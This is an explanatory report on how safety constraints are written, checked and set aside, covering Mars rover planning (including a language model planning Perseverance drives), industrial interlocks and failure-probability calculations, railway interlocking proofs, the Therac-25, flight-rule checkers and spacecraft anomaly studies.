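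Operators also found a way around the ground software's power forecast, which is pessimistic and would often have ruled out extra observations. The forecast does not count activities marked "optional", so operators gave that label to observations they wanted. They expected the rover to have enough energy, and it usually did. Hazelrig and colleagues list this practice under "Lie" in a set of tricks headed "Lie, Cheat, and Steal". It carried little risk because the onboard planner still applied the battery limits to the actual charge. Without that check, relabelling an activity would have amounted to an unapproved waiver.

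### A route planned by a language model

The onboard planner decides when the rover drives, and human drivers mark out the route with waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart. Between waypoints, the rover's navigation software steers around obstacles, using the shape of the ground to judge whether a path is safe. *Learning to Drive on Mars* (2026) points out that shape alone does not fully determine how a vehicle will behave. The wheels may slip on ground that looks passable, and in 2009 Spirit drove into sand and never got out.

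For Perseverance's drives on 8 and 10 December 2025, engineers had Claude, an Anthropic language model that can also analyse images, choose the waypoints. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) says that the model used orbital photographs and ground-slope data to identify features such as boulder fields and sand ripples, then produced a continuous path with waypoints. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that the model built the path from ten-metre segments, criticised and revised its own work, and wrote the commands in the rover's usual command language.

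The commands then had to pass two checks on Earth:

- **Simulation.** Engineers ran them through a virtual copy of the rover and verified more than 500,000 variables, to make sure that the commands were compatible with the flight software and to predict hazards along the route.
- **Review by the rover's drivers.** The drivers had pictures from the ground, which the model had not seen. These gave a clearer view of sand ripples on either side of a narrow corridor, and the drivers adjusted the route there.

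The second check appears only in Anthropic's account. JPL announced that the AI created the route "without the input of human route planners", which is true of the first draft but not of the route the rover followed. Anthropic calls the changes minor, but they concerned sand, the kind of hazard that had trapped Spirit, and the drivers found the problem because they had better information than the model.

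The rover covered 210 metres on the first drive and 246 on the second. Together, the two drives make up about one per cent of the 45 km it had driven by October 2026, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven* (2026). They show that a language model can produce a usable route, but two drives are too few to show how often it would choose a dangerous one. Anthropic reports that JPL's engineers expect the method to halve the time they spend on route planning. In August 2026 NASA was still testing an AI tool for preparing routes, according to Loupia's *Le rover Perseverance roule désormais presque seul sur Mars* (2026).

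Ho, Adang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Explainability for Planning Lunar Rover Trajectories under Uncertainty*, gave a language model the narrower job of answering scientists' questions about a rover's plan. In their simulation, based on NASA's VIPER Moon rover, a conventional planner must route the rover through three drilling sites to an exit point within 24 hours. It adds detours only if time would remain after a journey slower than 90 per cent of those simulated. The language model can run the planner again with different conditions, but it cannot override the result. When a user insisted on another order of sites, for example, the new plan took 24.45 hours and so broke the limit.

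A second language model, whose scores Ho and colleagues compared with human judgements, rated 90.9 per cent of the assistant's answers as faithful to the planner's output. When the assistant had no access to the planner and its documents, the figure was 26.7 per cent. Many of the remaining errors concerned the planner's reasons for its choices. The planner chooses candidate sites by a weighted sum of their expected scientific value and the uncertainty about that value, but the assistant sometimes described uncertainty as only a tie-breaker. A scientist who believed that answer could approve a plan that met every limit but did not reflect her priorities.

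## What can an industrial interlock guarantee?

On Earth Observing One, the executive's timer could switch off an instrument even after the planner's "off" command had failed. Industrial interlocks use similarly simple checks, comparing a few measurements with fixed limits rather than making plans or pursuing goals. This makes them easy to analyse, and engineers can estimate how often they will fail to act.

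### Sensor, logic and actuator

A sensor measures a condition, a logic unit compares the measurement with a limit, and an actuator blocks or stops the machine. In a chemical plant these might be a pressure gauge, a small safety computer and a valve that shuts off the feed. The process industry calls this a safety instrumented system.

GlobalSpec's *Safety Instrumented Systems* distinguishes permissives from trips. A permissive lets a process start or move on only when specified conditions hold. A trip takes a running process to a safe state when those conditions no longer hold. The interlock on a machine guard does both.

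Engineers usually keep these parts separate from the ordinary control system. According to *Safety instrumented functions and systems*, the safety system has its own logic unit and may have its own sensors, although its actuator sometimes works by forcing the normal control valve shut. Separation matters because a single fault could otherwise create a danger and disable the protection against it. For example, if a tank's level sensor jams at "half full", the controller will keep filling the tank, and a trip that uses the same sensor will never act.

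### The camera cover as a circuit

The camera-cover rule needs only a switch on the cover, wired in series with the thruster valves:

```
valve power = fire command AND cover switch closed
```

The circuit responds to the switch and not to the cover. When a fire command arrives, there are four possibilities:

| Cover | Switch | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | Closed | The thrusters fire |
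| Open | Open | The circuit blocks the firing |
| Closed | Open, because a wire has broken | The circuit blocks a harmless firing |
| Open | Closed, because the contact has stuck | The thrusters fire and dirty the lens |

The circuit satisfies its equation in all four cases, but an engineer can make the last case less likely by choosing a switch that carries current only when the cover is shut, so that a broken wire or a loss of power prevents firing. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which sets safety requirements for machinery, applies the same principle to guards. If part of the interlock fails or is missing, the machine must stop or be unable to start.

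The circuit also reacts too late if the cover opens during a firing. It cuts the power, but the valves take a moment to close and exhaust lingers around the lens. So the engineer needs another interlock to disable the cover's motor during a firing and for ten seconds afterwards. Machines have the same problem when a blade keeps spinning after the power goes off. If an operator could reach the blade in that time, the EU regulation requires a lock that keeps the guard shut until the danger has passed.

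### From a hazard study to a safety function

Two international standards describe how to decide which interlocks a plant needs. IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems in general, and IEC 61511 adapts it to the process industry. Under both, a team first works out what could go wrong, how often and how badly, and what protection already exists.

An interlock is only one layer of that protection. Honeywell's *Safety Life Cycle Per IEC ISA 61511* (2017) reproduces the standard's picture of the layers, which run from process design through ordinary control, alarms and automatic shutdown to the surrounding community's emergency response. Under the EU's machinery rules, manufacturers must likewise eliminate a hazard by design if they can, and add protective devices only for the risk that remains. Apollo's planners similarly changed a mission profile because no rule would work.

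Suppose a vessel can burst if its pressure control fails, and the team expects that failure once every ten years. A relief valve prevents nine bursts out of ten, which leaves one every 100 years. If the company will accept only one in 10,000 years, the plant needs a safety function that fails no more than once in 100 demands. The team might specify it as "if the pressure exceeds 12 bar, close the feed valve within two seconds", with a maximum probability of failure on demand of 0.01.

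The standards group such targets into safety integrity levels, or SILs. The study notes in Knowt's *Safety Instrumented Systems* list them as follows:

| Level | Average probability of failure on demand |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 |

### The probability of failure on demand

The most important failures in this calculation are dangerous and undetected. A feed valve that has seized open causes no trouble in normal operation, so nobody notices until a test or an emergency.

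Let λ be the rate of such failures per hour and *T* the number of hours between tests. If a test finds every fault, the chance that the device is broken *t* hours later is about λ*t*. This chance rises from zero to λ*T* just before the next test, so its average is

PFD ≈ λ*T*/2,

where PFD stands for probability of failure on demand. The full formula in The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024) adds repair time and the faults that the system detects by itself, which this example ignores.

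With one dangerous undetected failure per million hours and a yearly test (8,760 hours),

PFD ≈ 0.000001 × 8,760 / 2 ≈ 0.0044.

This lies within SIL 2 and meets the target of 0.01 for the vessel. The trip and the relief valve together would reduce the expected frequency of a burst to about one in 23,000 years.

The result depends heavily on how many failures the test finds. Suppose the yearly test misses a tenth of the failures, and these stay hidden until the company replaces the equipment after ten years. The missed failures are ten times rarer but last ten times longer, so they contribute 0.0044. The total nearly doubles, to 0.0083.

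### Why a second channel helps less than expected

The company could add a second sensor, logic unit and valve, and let either channel shut off the feed. If the two channels fail independently, the chance that both are broken after *t* hours is about (λ*t*)². The average over the interval is (λ*T*)²/3, or 0.000026, about 170 times lower than for one channel. Lundteigen and Rausand explain in *PFD formulas in IEC 61508* that the standard reaches this result by using average downtimes of half the test interval for a single failed channel and a third for a failed pair.

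But some events disable both channels. The same sludge can block both pressure gauges, or a technician can set both to the wrong limit. Engineers represent these shared causes by a fraction β of all dangerous failures:

PFD ≈ ((1 − β)λ*T*)²/3 + βλ*T*/2.

If β is 10 per cent, the first term is 0.00002 and the second 0.00044. The total of 0.00046 is only about ten times lower than the figure for a single channel, and shared causes account for 95 per cent of it. A third identical channel would hardly help. The company would gain more from a different make of sensor, or from having different people maintain the two channels.

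The 10 per cent figure is illustrative. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) based the values of β in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* on operating experience and wrote checklists for particular types of equipment.

All these figures give the probability that the equipment will fail to do what its specification requires. They do not account for errors in the specification itself. If the vessel can burst at 10 bar, a trip set at 12 bar will not protect it, however reliable the sensor is. A pressure trip will also not help if the real danger is a leak of poisonous gas. Two channels built to the same mistaken specification will have the same flaw, and both will pass a test against that specification.

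### Railway interlocking

Railway signalling is probably the best case for a guarantee. A railway interlocking prevents signals and points (the movable rails at a junction) from directing trains into danger. In *Towards the verification of a generic interlocking logic*, Cimatti, Griggio and Redondi (2024) compare its control over stretches of track to a mutual exclusion protocol, which stops two computer programs from using the same resource at once.

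The designers of a railway interlocking have a complete map of the track, signals and points. Trains can go only where the rails lead, and for most purposes a section of track is either clear or occupied. If anything is in doubt, the interlocking can keep the signals red, and the trains will normally be safe where they stop.

The rules of a railway interlocking resemble the rule about the camera cover. For example, points may move only if the system has confirmed that every track section over them is clear. *Industrial-Strength Verification of Solid State Interlocking Programs* (Iliasov, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) describes SafeCap, a program that checks interlocking software against 55 such rules.

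A typical interlocking in the study had 1,500 to 2,500 yes-or-no variables. With 2,000 variables there are 2²⁰⁰⁰ possible combinations, far too many to examine, so SafeCap uses induction. It proves that a principle holds when the system starts and that every update preserves it. The principle therefore always holds, because the system can change only through those updates.

One interlocking, with 140 routes and 48 sets of points, had 11,078 possible updates. Checking each against 55 principles required about 600,000 small proofs, which a desktop computer with 16 processor cores completed in 37 seconds.

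By 2021 SafeCap had checked 26 British interlockings. In six trials it found known errors, some of them planted, in minutes rather than the weeks that manual checking takes. Some of the violations it reported were intentional exceptions, such as places where engineers had allowed one train to approach another so that the two could couple. At that time engineers used SafeCap in addition to manual checks and tests.

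The Paris metro also uses formally proved software. In *Industrialising A Proof-based Verification Approach Of Computerised Interlocking Systems*, Behnia, Mammar and colleagues (2008) proved that an interlocking already operating on line 3bis would not allow collisions or derailments. In *25 Years of Formal Methods at RATP*, Bonvoisin (2016) reports that the metro's operator later ran its own proofs on train-control software that had passed its suppliers' usual checks, and found unsafe bugs every time. He adds that line 14's train-protection software, developed with formal proof, had needed no changes since the line opened in 1998. Bonvoisin headed the division responsible for this work, so he had reason to present it favourably, but finding bugs that the usual checks missed is strong evidence for adding proof to those checks.

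These proofs still depend on facts outside the software. Behnia and colleagues had to restate "no collision" in terms of the control system's inputs and outputs before they could prove it, so the result holds for real trains only if the inputs are accurate. SafeCap's proofs assume that electricians wired the equipment as the plans show. If the plans show two sets of points always moving together, someone must check that the real ones do.

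Iliasov and colleagues consider it "almost hopeless" to prove in the strictest sense that trains cannot collide, because drivers sometimes misjudge their braking and pass red signals. SafeCap therefore proves that the software follows signalling principles, such as keeping a clear stretch of track beyond a red signal. Support for the principles themselves comes from expert review and about two centuries of railway experience, which is longer than most other industries have had to learn which rules they need.

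### The Therac-25

The designers of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, relied on software for protection that earlier models had provided in hardware. The machine gave two kinds of treatment. In one, magnets spread out a weak electron beam and aimed it directly at the patient. In the other, a much stronger electron beam struck a metal foil, which turned it into X-rays. The strong beam would be extremely dangerous without the foil, so the essential rule was as simple as the one about the camera cover: "no strong beam unless the foil is in place".

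On models before the Therac-25, the software only made the machine easier to operate, according to Computing Cases' *System Safety*. The Therac-25's designers removed many of the hardware interlocks and made the software almost entirely responsible for safety. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes how six patients received massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. Some died and others were seriously injured.

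Only 11 Therac-25 machines were in use. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, a lecture on Leveson and Turner's article, Feitelson attributes the accidents to race conditions in how the software read the operator's input. A race condition is a fault in which the result depends on the exact timing of events, so it may never appear in a test that enters the same data at a different speed.

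The first safety analysis of the Therac-25 left out the software, according to *The Therac-25 Incidents*. A calculation of failure on demand could easily miss software errors too. It treats failures as random events that occur at a steady rate, such as a valve seizing, whereas a programming error is there from the first day and causes harm whenever the right conditions occur. A second computer running the same program would have the same error.

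In 1987 the manufacturer, AECL, announced several changes, including a circuit that detected an unsafe level of radiation and shut off the beam after a single pulse, without having to identify the cause. Leveson and Turner call it an independent safety mechanism against a wide range of hardware failures and software errors.

The Therac-25 shows why protection should be separate from control, but Leveson and Turner write that in most computer-related accidents, the program met its requirements and the requirements were wrong or incomplete. Independent hardware built to the same requirements would not have helped. Separate protection has also become rarer. Leveson observes in *The Therac-25*, a follow-up thirty years after the accidents, that software often controls the hardware backups that remain.

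### When a trip is the wrong response

A trip works well for a plant that can shut off its feed and wait, but an aircraft must keep flying until it lands. Shutting down an overheating engine is sensible on a test stand but might cause a crash just after take-off. The EU's machinery rules allow for the same limitation on the ground by not requiring an emergency stop on a machine if stopping it would not reduce the risk.

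A trip that always aborted would have been wrong for much of the lunar module's descent, because Apollo's rules favored landing after the first five minutes. To work correctly, the trip would have needed to check the time, the propellant, and which systems still worked.

Automatic action in flight can still work if a measurement reliably indicates danger and one response is clearly best. Apollo 11's automatic launch abort is an example, since the crew had a means of escape but would have had no time to debate.

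False alarms are also more serious in flight. If a broken sensor shuts down a plant, the company usually loses only production, so designers can accept some unnecessary trips. They can reduce the number by requiring several channels to agree. With the same failure rate, yearly test and β as before, The 61508 Association's formulas give these results:

| Arrangement | Probability of failing to trip | Can one faulty channel cause a false trip? |
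|---|---|---|
| One channel | 0.0044 | Yes |
| Either of two can trip | 0.00046 | Yes |
| Both of two must agree | 0.0088 | No |
| Any two of three must agree | 0.00050 | No |

An interlock that trips when two of three channels signal a hazard is nearly as reliable at tripping as one that trips when either of two channels does, and a single faulty channel can't cause a false trip. The safety integrity level measures only failures to trip. But for an aircraft or a spacecraft in descent, an unnecessary trip can be just as deadly, so designers also have to set a limit on unnecessary trips.

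### Learned components in safety functions

Safety functions are starting to use machine learning, for instance in cameras that stop a robot when a person comes near. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) covers three situations: AI inside a safety function, a conventional safety function that guards a machine controlled by AI, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. It offers guidance rather than requirements, as Nemko's *ISO/IEC TR 5469* notes. A more detailed technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is to follow. The comment period for a draft of its third part, which contains examples, closed on 11 April 2026.

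The conventional guard is the easiest of these to justify. If a learned program controls a robot arm inside a fence, an ordinary switch on the gate can cut the arm's power. The failure calculation applies to the switch, so nobody has to predict what the program will do.

The calculation fits poorly if the learned component is the sensor. A vision system may miss a person who is crouching or wearing an unusual colour, even when no part has broken. A yearly test with people standing upright would not reveal this. A second copy of the system viewing the same scene would probably miss the person too, so β for such errors could be close to 100 per cent.

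European Regulation 2023/1230 will apply from 20 January 2027 and requires an outside body to assess safety functions that use machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". It's unclear whether the phrase covers a model that no longer learns after its release. Intertek (2025), a product-testing company, argues that it does, because the model's behaviour evolved during training. If it doesn't, manufacturers of such models could avoid the compulsory assessment.

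The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Under an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, the Act's detailed requirements for high-risk systems will no longer apply directly to AI safety components in machines. The European Union instead instructed the Commission to add equivalent requirements to the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028.

Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* criticises the change because AI increasingly does what mechanical safeguards used to do. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) answers this kind of concern by saying that the EU has moved the obligations rather than abolished them, but adds that their effect will depend on what the Commission writes. As of August 2026, no official European standard explained how AI could meet the machinery rules. In the meantime, manufacturers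 may use standards written for the AI Act. According to IBF Solutions, the first of these, on company quality management, received official recognition in October 2026.

The machinery rules already set some limits on self-evolving machines. For example, a machine's control system must not cause it to act "beyond its defined task and movement space". An engineer can enforce the movement space with switches at the ends of a robot's track. But a switch can detect that the robot has gone beyond its task only if someone has defined the task by positions, speeds or other quantities that a sensor can measure.

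## How can anyone check that the written constraints are right and complete?

A pressure trip can pass every test against its specification and still be set too high. Anyone who checks a set of written constraints therefore has three separate questions to answer:

| Question | Methods | What people compare |
|---|---|---|
| Does the plan obey the rules? | Automatic plan checkers and flight-rule checkers | A plan with the formal rules |
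| Do the formal rules match the engineers' intent? | Expert review, tests against a second specification, model checking | The formal rules or the program with a separate statement of what they should achieve |
| Is a rule missing? | Hazard studies, simulations, records of anomalies and accidents | The rules with what can happen, or has happened, in the world |

A program can check by itself whether the rules are obeyed. To check that a rule was written as intended, people need a second statement of the rule to compare it with. To find a missing rule, they need knowledge that the existing rules don't contain.

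### Checking plans against rules

A checker can be much simpler than a planner because it only has to examine one finished plan, not search through a vast number of possible ones. *Automatic Generation of Test Oracles* describes the checker that Feather and Smith built for Remote Agent. It loaded each plan into a database and turned each of the planner's constraints into a query. The model held more than 200 constraints, counting every clause separately, so they wrote a program to translate them. Checking a typical plan took about two minutes, and the team checked thousands of plans.

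The checker also had to show why a plan passed. One constraint required every idle period of the ion engine to lie directly between two periods of thrust. A plan with no idle periods satisfies this constraint trivially, so its pass gives no evidence that the planner handles idle periods correctly. Feather and Smith made the checker report trivial passes separately so testers could see which constraints their plans had never exercised.

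Mission teams can use the same method on commands prepared by people or conventional software. NASA's LADEE probe, which studied the Moon's thin atmosphere and dust in 2013 and 2014, received a new list of timed commands every day. Kurklu and Havelund (2020), in *A Flight Rule Checker for the LADEE Lunar Spacecraft*, report that the mission programmed 37 flight rules in a notation called TraceContract and actively used 31. The person responsible for the command lists later recalled that the checker found errors in "perhaps every other command sequencing cycle". This is one person's recollection and doesn't show how serious the errors were, but it suggests that people who knew the spacecraft well still broke written rules regularly.

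Before the mission, Barringer, Havelund and colleagues, in *Checking Flight Rules with TRACECONTRACT*, tried the notation on eight rules drawn from three NASA missions. One rule was "No firing of main thrusters while spacecraft is in fine point mode", a mode that holds the spacecraft precisely steady, for example to collect science data. The core of the code, slightly rearranged, is:

```
require {
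  case COMMAND("SET_MODE", 2, _, _) =>
    state {
      case COMMAND("FIRE_MAIN_THRUSTER", _, _, _) => error
      case COMMAND("SET_MODE", x, _, _) if x != 2 => ok
    }
}
```

Mode 2 is fine point mode, and an underscore stands for any value. After the checker reads a command to enter mode 2, it treats any firing command as an error until it reads a command to change to another mode.

The code misses two cases that the English sentence covers. If the spacecraft is already in fine point mode when the list begins, the list doesn't include the command that triggers the check. If a long firing begins just before the spacecraft enters fine point mode, the firing continues into the forbidden mode, but the code accepts the order of the commands. The camera-cover rule had the same problem when the cover opened during a firing.

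An engineer could repair both gaps in a few lines. LADEE's checker, for instance, accepted the spacecraft's expected state as an input, so a rule could start from that. But someone has to notice the gap first. Kurklu and Havelund say their biggest difficulties were finding programming patterns that worked and identifying which command parameters the English rules referred to. They say coding errors were not a problem.

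Some rules also cannot be checked from a command list alone. Barringer and colleagues give the example of never pointing an instrument into the Sun. They suggest checking this rule with a simulator, because the order and timing of commands do not show where the Sun will be.

### Testing the meaning of Remote Agent's rules

Remote Agent's checker took its constraints from the planner's own model, so it copied any mistakes in them, as the generated checks on Earth Observing One did. According to *Challenges and Methods in Testing the Remote Agent Planner* (Smith, Feather and Muscettola, 2000), the team addressed this by writing a small second set of requirements in formal logic, and spacecraft engineers reviewed English versions of them. A program then tested each plan against the formal versions.

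The planner's language was so restricted that modellers sometimes had to split one obvious rule into several compatibilities. Smith also wrote some of the original rules as single queries in the checker's database language and ran them on the finished plans. A plan that broke the original rule could reveal that the modellers had lost part of it in the split.

Both checks depended on having suitable plans to examine. The planner had billions of possible inputs, including different goals, starting states and turning times. The testers described these inputs with 20 parameters, chose a few values for each, and generated cases that covered every pair of values for any two parameters. With 20 yes-or-no settings, for example, eight well-chosen tests can cover every pair, while covering every combination would take more than a million.

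When one of these tests failed, the testers often couldn't tell which of its unusual values was responsible, so they added a second set of cases, each changing only one value in a scenario known to work. Published counts of all the cases, including some tests of the planner's connections to other software, range from 267 to 289. Each round of testing took about six work-weeks, mainly because people had to update the tests after software changes and work out why cases had failed.

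The two systematic sets of tests found 129 faults, and 64 more were found through other tests or by chance during development. Of the 84 known faults that led to an incorrect plan or to no plan in time, the systematic tests found 74, or 88 per cent. Nobody knows how many faults remained undetected, and Smith and colleagues acknowledge that they had no objective measure of the planner's reliability.

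The systematic tests missed some faults. One depended on three values together: the engine's start-up time, the time until the next navigation pictures, and the length of the turn to the first asteroid. Testing every pair of values can miss such a fault. The testers had also assumed that turns lasted at most 20 minutes, when real ones could take more than an hour.

Bernard and colleagues report that most of the planner faults found in the last four months were failures to find a plan in time, not plans that broke a rule. For the final two-day scenario, the team identified 25 times at which the plan's structure would change, tested 88 start times at, near or between them, and found two more faults. The team concluded that the planner would fail to find a plan at about 0.5 per cent of possible start times, and prepared procedures for that case.

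The written model also needed far more correction than the search program. Of the 233 problem reports about the planner, about 45 per cent concerned the model and fewer than 10 per cent the search program. A report could be a request for a change as well as a fault, and the team concentrated its tests on the model, which partly explains the difference. The difference still suggests that projects reusing a mature planner should expect most of their work to be in describing the new spacecraft.

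### The missing lock

Tests cover only the timings that occur while they run. A model checker explores every state that a simplified, finite model of a program can reach. If it finds a violation, it prints the steps that led there.

In April and May 1997, a group at NASA's Ames Research Center used the SPIN model checker on part of Remote Agent's executive, the component that carried out plans. The executive recorded the conditions that each running task relied on, such as a camera being on, and a background process checked that these conditions still held. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, describes the two properties the group tested: a task must release its claims on such conditions before it ends, and if a condition fails, every task that relies on it must stop.

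The group spent 12 person-weeks turning about 3,000 lines of code into a 500-line model, and about one more week checking it. SPIN's results led them to five errors, one of which merely wasted time. Another could make the background process miss a failure:

1. The process checks for new events and finds none, so it decides to sleep.
2. Before it falls asleep, an event arrives.
3. The process goes to sleep anyway and does not notice the event.

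The group proposed a "critical section", a kind of lock that prevents any other process from running between the check and the sleep.

In May 1999, the same mistake stopped Remote Agent in flight, this time in a part of the executive that programmers had written after the 1997 study. Two processes used signals to wake each other. One process missed a signal that arrived after its check but before it went to sleep, and the two deadlocked, each waiting for the other. The deadlock had not occurred in more than 300 hours of system tests on the ground.

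The planner's constraints did not contribute to this failure. The plan correctly included the engine shutdown that never happened, so even a perfect check of the plan or the domain model would have found no error.

The Ames group then tried to find the fault without help from the team that had already diagnosed it. They received the code on a Friday, three days after the failure. Some of them read it and picked out about 700 suspicious lines, without telling the others where they thought the fault was. By Sunday the others had written a small model in Java, and a model checker had found the deadlock.

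This shows that the method can find a real fault quickly once people know roughly where to look. It is weaker evidence that the group would have found the fault in the whole program before the flight, because they already knew that the failure involved communication between a planner process and an executive process, and some of them recognised the pattern from 1997.

Havelund and colleagues conclude that model checking can find dangerous errors that ordinary tests are very unlikely to trigger. They recommend checking the program as well as its design, because the code contains details that the design lacks. Their 1997 study covered only part of the executive because they meant it to evaluate the method and lacked the resources for a full check.

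### Counterexamples that no planner would produce

Engineers can also run a model checker on a planner's domain model. They state a safety property, and the checker searches for a sequence of actions that the model allows but that violates the property. Unlike a plan checker, it covers plans that nobody has generated yet.

Model checking can also raise false alarms. *Goal-constrained planning domain model verification of safety properties* (Shrinah and Eder, 2018) gives the example of a microwave oven that enters an error state when started with the door open. A model checker reports this sequence as a violation. But if the goal is to heat food and the oven can't do that from the error state, a planner will never choose this sequence and will close the door first.

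Shrinah and Eder found the same problem in earlier research. Engineers wanted to know whether a model allowed plans with fewer than five data-producing activities. The memory could hold four blocks of data, and two other activities could free space. The model checker found a sequence that ran both space-freeing activities at the start, while the memory was empty, and then filled the memory, leaving no room for the fifth data-producing activity. But the planner's goal was to schedule all five, so it would have rejected the sequence as incomplete.

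Designers who take such alarms seriously may add restrictions that block useful plans. Shrinah and Eder therefore look only for sequences that break the safety property and also reach the goal. If *p* is the property, *g* is the goal and F means "at some point", they ask the model checker to prove

¬(F ¬*p* ∧ F *g*).

They also make the model stop as soon as it reaches the goal, because a planner would stop there. Any counterexample is then a plan that reaches the goal and breaks the rule on the way.

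A planner can do this search itself if it supports PDDL 3's trajectory constraints. For the camera cover, an engineer would keep the normal goal and add a requirement to break the rule:

```
(:constraints
  (sometime (and (firing) (not (cover-closed)))))
```

If the planner finds a plan, the model allows the thrusters to dirty the lens. If it searches every possibility and finds no plan, the model is safe for that starting state and goal.

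The result may not hold for other goals. A gap in the model that does no harm today may matter when operators set a new goal, and Perseverance's operators regularly give its planner new activities. The guarantee also applies only to planners that never add unnecessary steps, since Shrinah and Eder exclude plans that contain them. The broader search produces more false alarms, but some may point to real errors in the model that a later goal would expose.

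### A rule lost between two documents

Engineers on Mars Polar Lander wrote down a constraint in English but did not carry it through to the code. NASA lost contact with the lander on 3 December 1999, as it was about to enter the Martian atmosphere. The lander sent no data during its descent, so JPL's review board could identify only the most probable cause.

Each of the lander's three legs had a sensor to detect the ground, and the software was to shut down the descent engines at touchdown. Engineers knew that the sensors could be triggered briefly as the legs unfolded, about 1,500 metres up. Under the system requirements, the software was therefore not to use the sensor data until the lander was 12 metres above the surface, but it was to begin reading the sensors much earlier to keep the processor load steady.

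The software requirements included the early readings but omitted the ban on using them, and did not mention false signals from the legs. The program probably recorded a touchdown when the legs unfolded and kept that record. When it began to act on touchdown signals at about 40 metres, it would have used the old record and shut down the engines. The lander would then have hit the ground at about 22 metres per second (80 km/h).

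To find the missing rule, someone had to compare the software requirements with the system requirements, or test the program with the signals that unfolding legs produce. Checking the program against the software requirements would not have revealed the omission, because the rule was missing from those requirements. The software document also left out the reason for the rule. A programmer who had read about the false signals might have thought to erase them, even without the 12-metre limit.

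### Translating requirements automatically

Language models can now do part of the translation from English into logic. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) describes a system in which a language model breaks a requirement into its parts and fixed rules assemble these into a formula. On real aerospace requirements, every formula was syntactically valid, and 88.4 per cent had the right meaning. A plan checker would also accept the formulas with the wrong meaning, so someone still has to compare each formula with the original sentence.

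*Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* also reports that the performance of 2025 models on standard planning problems fell by about half when researchers added constraints in English. This happened whether the models wrote plans directly or wrote a formal description for a planner to solve. Newer models probably do better, but even a perfect translation of Mars Polar Lander's software requirements would have reproduced the omission.

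### Rules that nobody wrote

Engineers can look for missing rules by studying hazards before an accident, as they do for interlocks, and by studying the failures that occur anyway. Failure records give some idea of how often a rule was absent or wrong.

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, analysed 34 incidents involving industrial control systems in *Out of Control* (second edition, 2003). It assigned each incident a main cause according to the stage at which things had gone wrong:

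| Stage | Share of the 34 incidents |
|---|---|
| Specification | 44% |
| Changes after the system entered service | 21% |
| Design and implementation | 15% |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% |

Specification was the largest category, with 15 incidents. The sample is so small that, even if it had been random, the true share could plausibly be from about 30 to 60 per cent. It was not random, because it contains only incidents that investigators knew about and could analyse. Assigning each incident a single main cause also hides cases in which a poor specification and poor maintenance both contributed. The study supports the claim that specification errors are common in serious incidents, but not a precise figure for industry as a whole.

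Spacecraft software had a similar problem before launch. In *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems*, Lutz (1993) examined 87 safety-related software errors from the Voyager probes and 122 from Galileo, all found during integration and system testing. Most of the critical errors involved requirements or the interfaces between parts of the system, according to a later paper by Lutz and Mikulski.

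That paper, Lutz and Mikulski, in *Empirical Analysis of Safety-Critical Anomalies During Operations*, covers what went wrong after launch. They studied all 199 critical anomaly reports from seven spacecraft that had launched between 1989 and 1999, up to August 2001. Two analysts classified each report separately and then settled their disagreements. Their categories record what engineers changed in response:

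| What engineers changed | Reports | Share of 199 |
|---|---|---|
| Procedures or documents | 61 | 31% |
| Software on the ground | 45 | 23% |
| Software on the spacecraft | 44 | 22% |

The remaining reports led to other kinds of response. In about a third of the reports that led to a change in the spacecraft's software (roughly 15, or 7 per cent of all reports), engineers added a new requirement to handle a rare but serious event or to compensate for failed or limited hardware.

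The 7 per cent figure is compatible with the regulator's 44 per cent because the two studies counted different things. The regulator asked what caused each incident, while Lutz and Mikulski recorded what engineers repaired. A missing rule could also lead to a new procedure, especially since parts on a spacecraft are hard to replace. In one case, operators first adopted a procedure that avoided the dangerous situation, and engineers later added software to handle it. The 7 per cent therefore probably understates how often the written requirements were incomplete.

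The sample is also limited, because Lutz and Mikulski chose missions that had filled in the anomaly database consistently, and two of the seven spacecraft supplied 120 of the 199 reports. A spacecraft with many reports may have had more trouble, a longer mission or more careful operators. Some reports covered near misses or behaviour that only surprised the operators, so not every report describes a software fault.

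Studies of other software have found different results. Lutz and Mikulski cite Lauesen and Vinter, who found that missing requirements were the most common cause of the defects in 200 reports made soon after a product's release. They also cite Leszak and colleagues, who found that implementation errors took up 75 per cent of the effort in a large project before its release. Developers may remove many implementation errors before release because they can test the program against a specification, while missing requirements are more likely to be noticed only when the software is in use.

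The spacecraft reports also suggest where to look for missing rules. Only 36 of the 199 anomalies, or 18 per cent, happened during critical phases such as launch, landing or entering orbit. About a third arose during recovery from an earlier fault, during a special procedure such as calibrating an instrument, or after a hardware failure. Simulations that cover only the normal mission, including its critical phases, will therefore miss many of the situations in which these anomalies occurred.

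## When have people set written constraints aside, and what followed?

The people bound by a rule may decide not to follow it, even if engineers wrote it correctly and checked it thoroughly. They may have a good reason, because nobody foresaw their situation. Or the rule may fit the situation exactly, but following it would mean missing a launch date or losing a day's production. A waiver process should separate these cases before anyone acts.

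### What a waiver records

NASA's general procedure for exceptions requires a reason, an estimate of the added risk and the consent of the people who would bear that risk. An exception to a single flight rule can be very detailed. One appears in the flight rules annex for STS-117, a shuttle flight to the International Space Station in June 2007, and modified the standing rule on choosing a landing site. The standing rule limited some approach paths because a returning orbiter could endanger people on the ground.

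The annex records:

- which paragraphs of the standing rule change for this flight, with "no exceptions" written against the others;
- the evidence, an updated risk analysis and a newer population database, which together improved the estimated risk of re-entry by about 15 per cent;
- the new limits, such as a band of approach paths to one Californian runway that controllers should avoid "when feasible";
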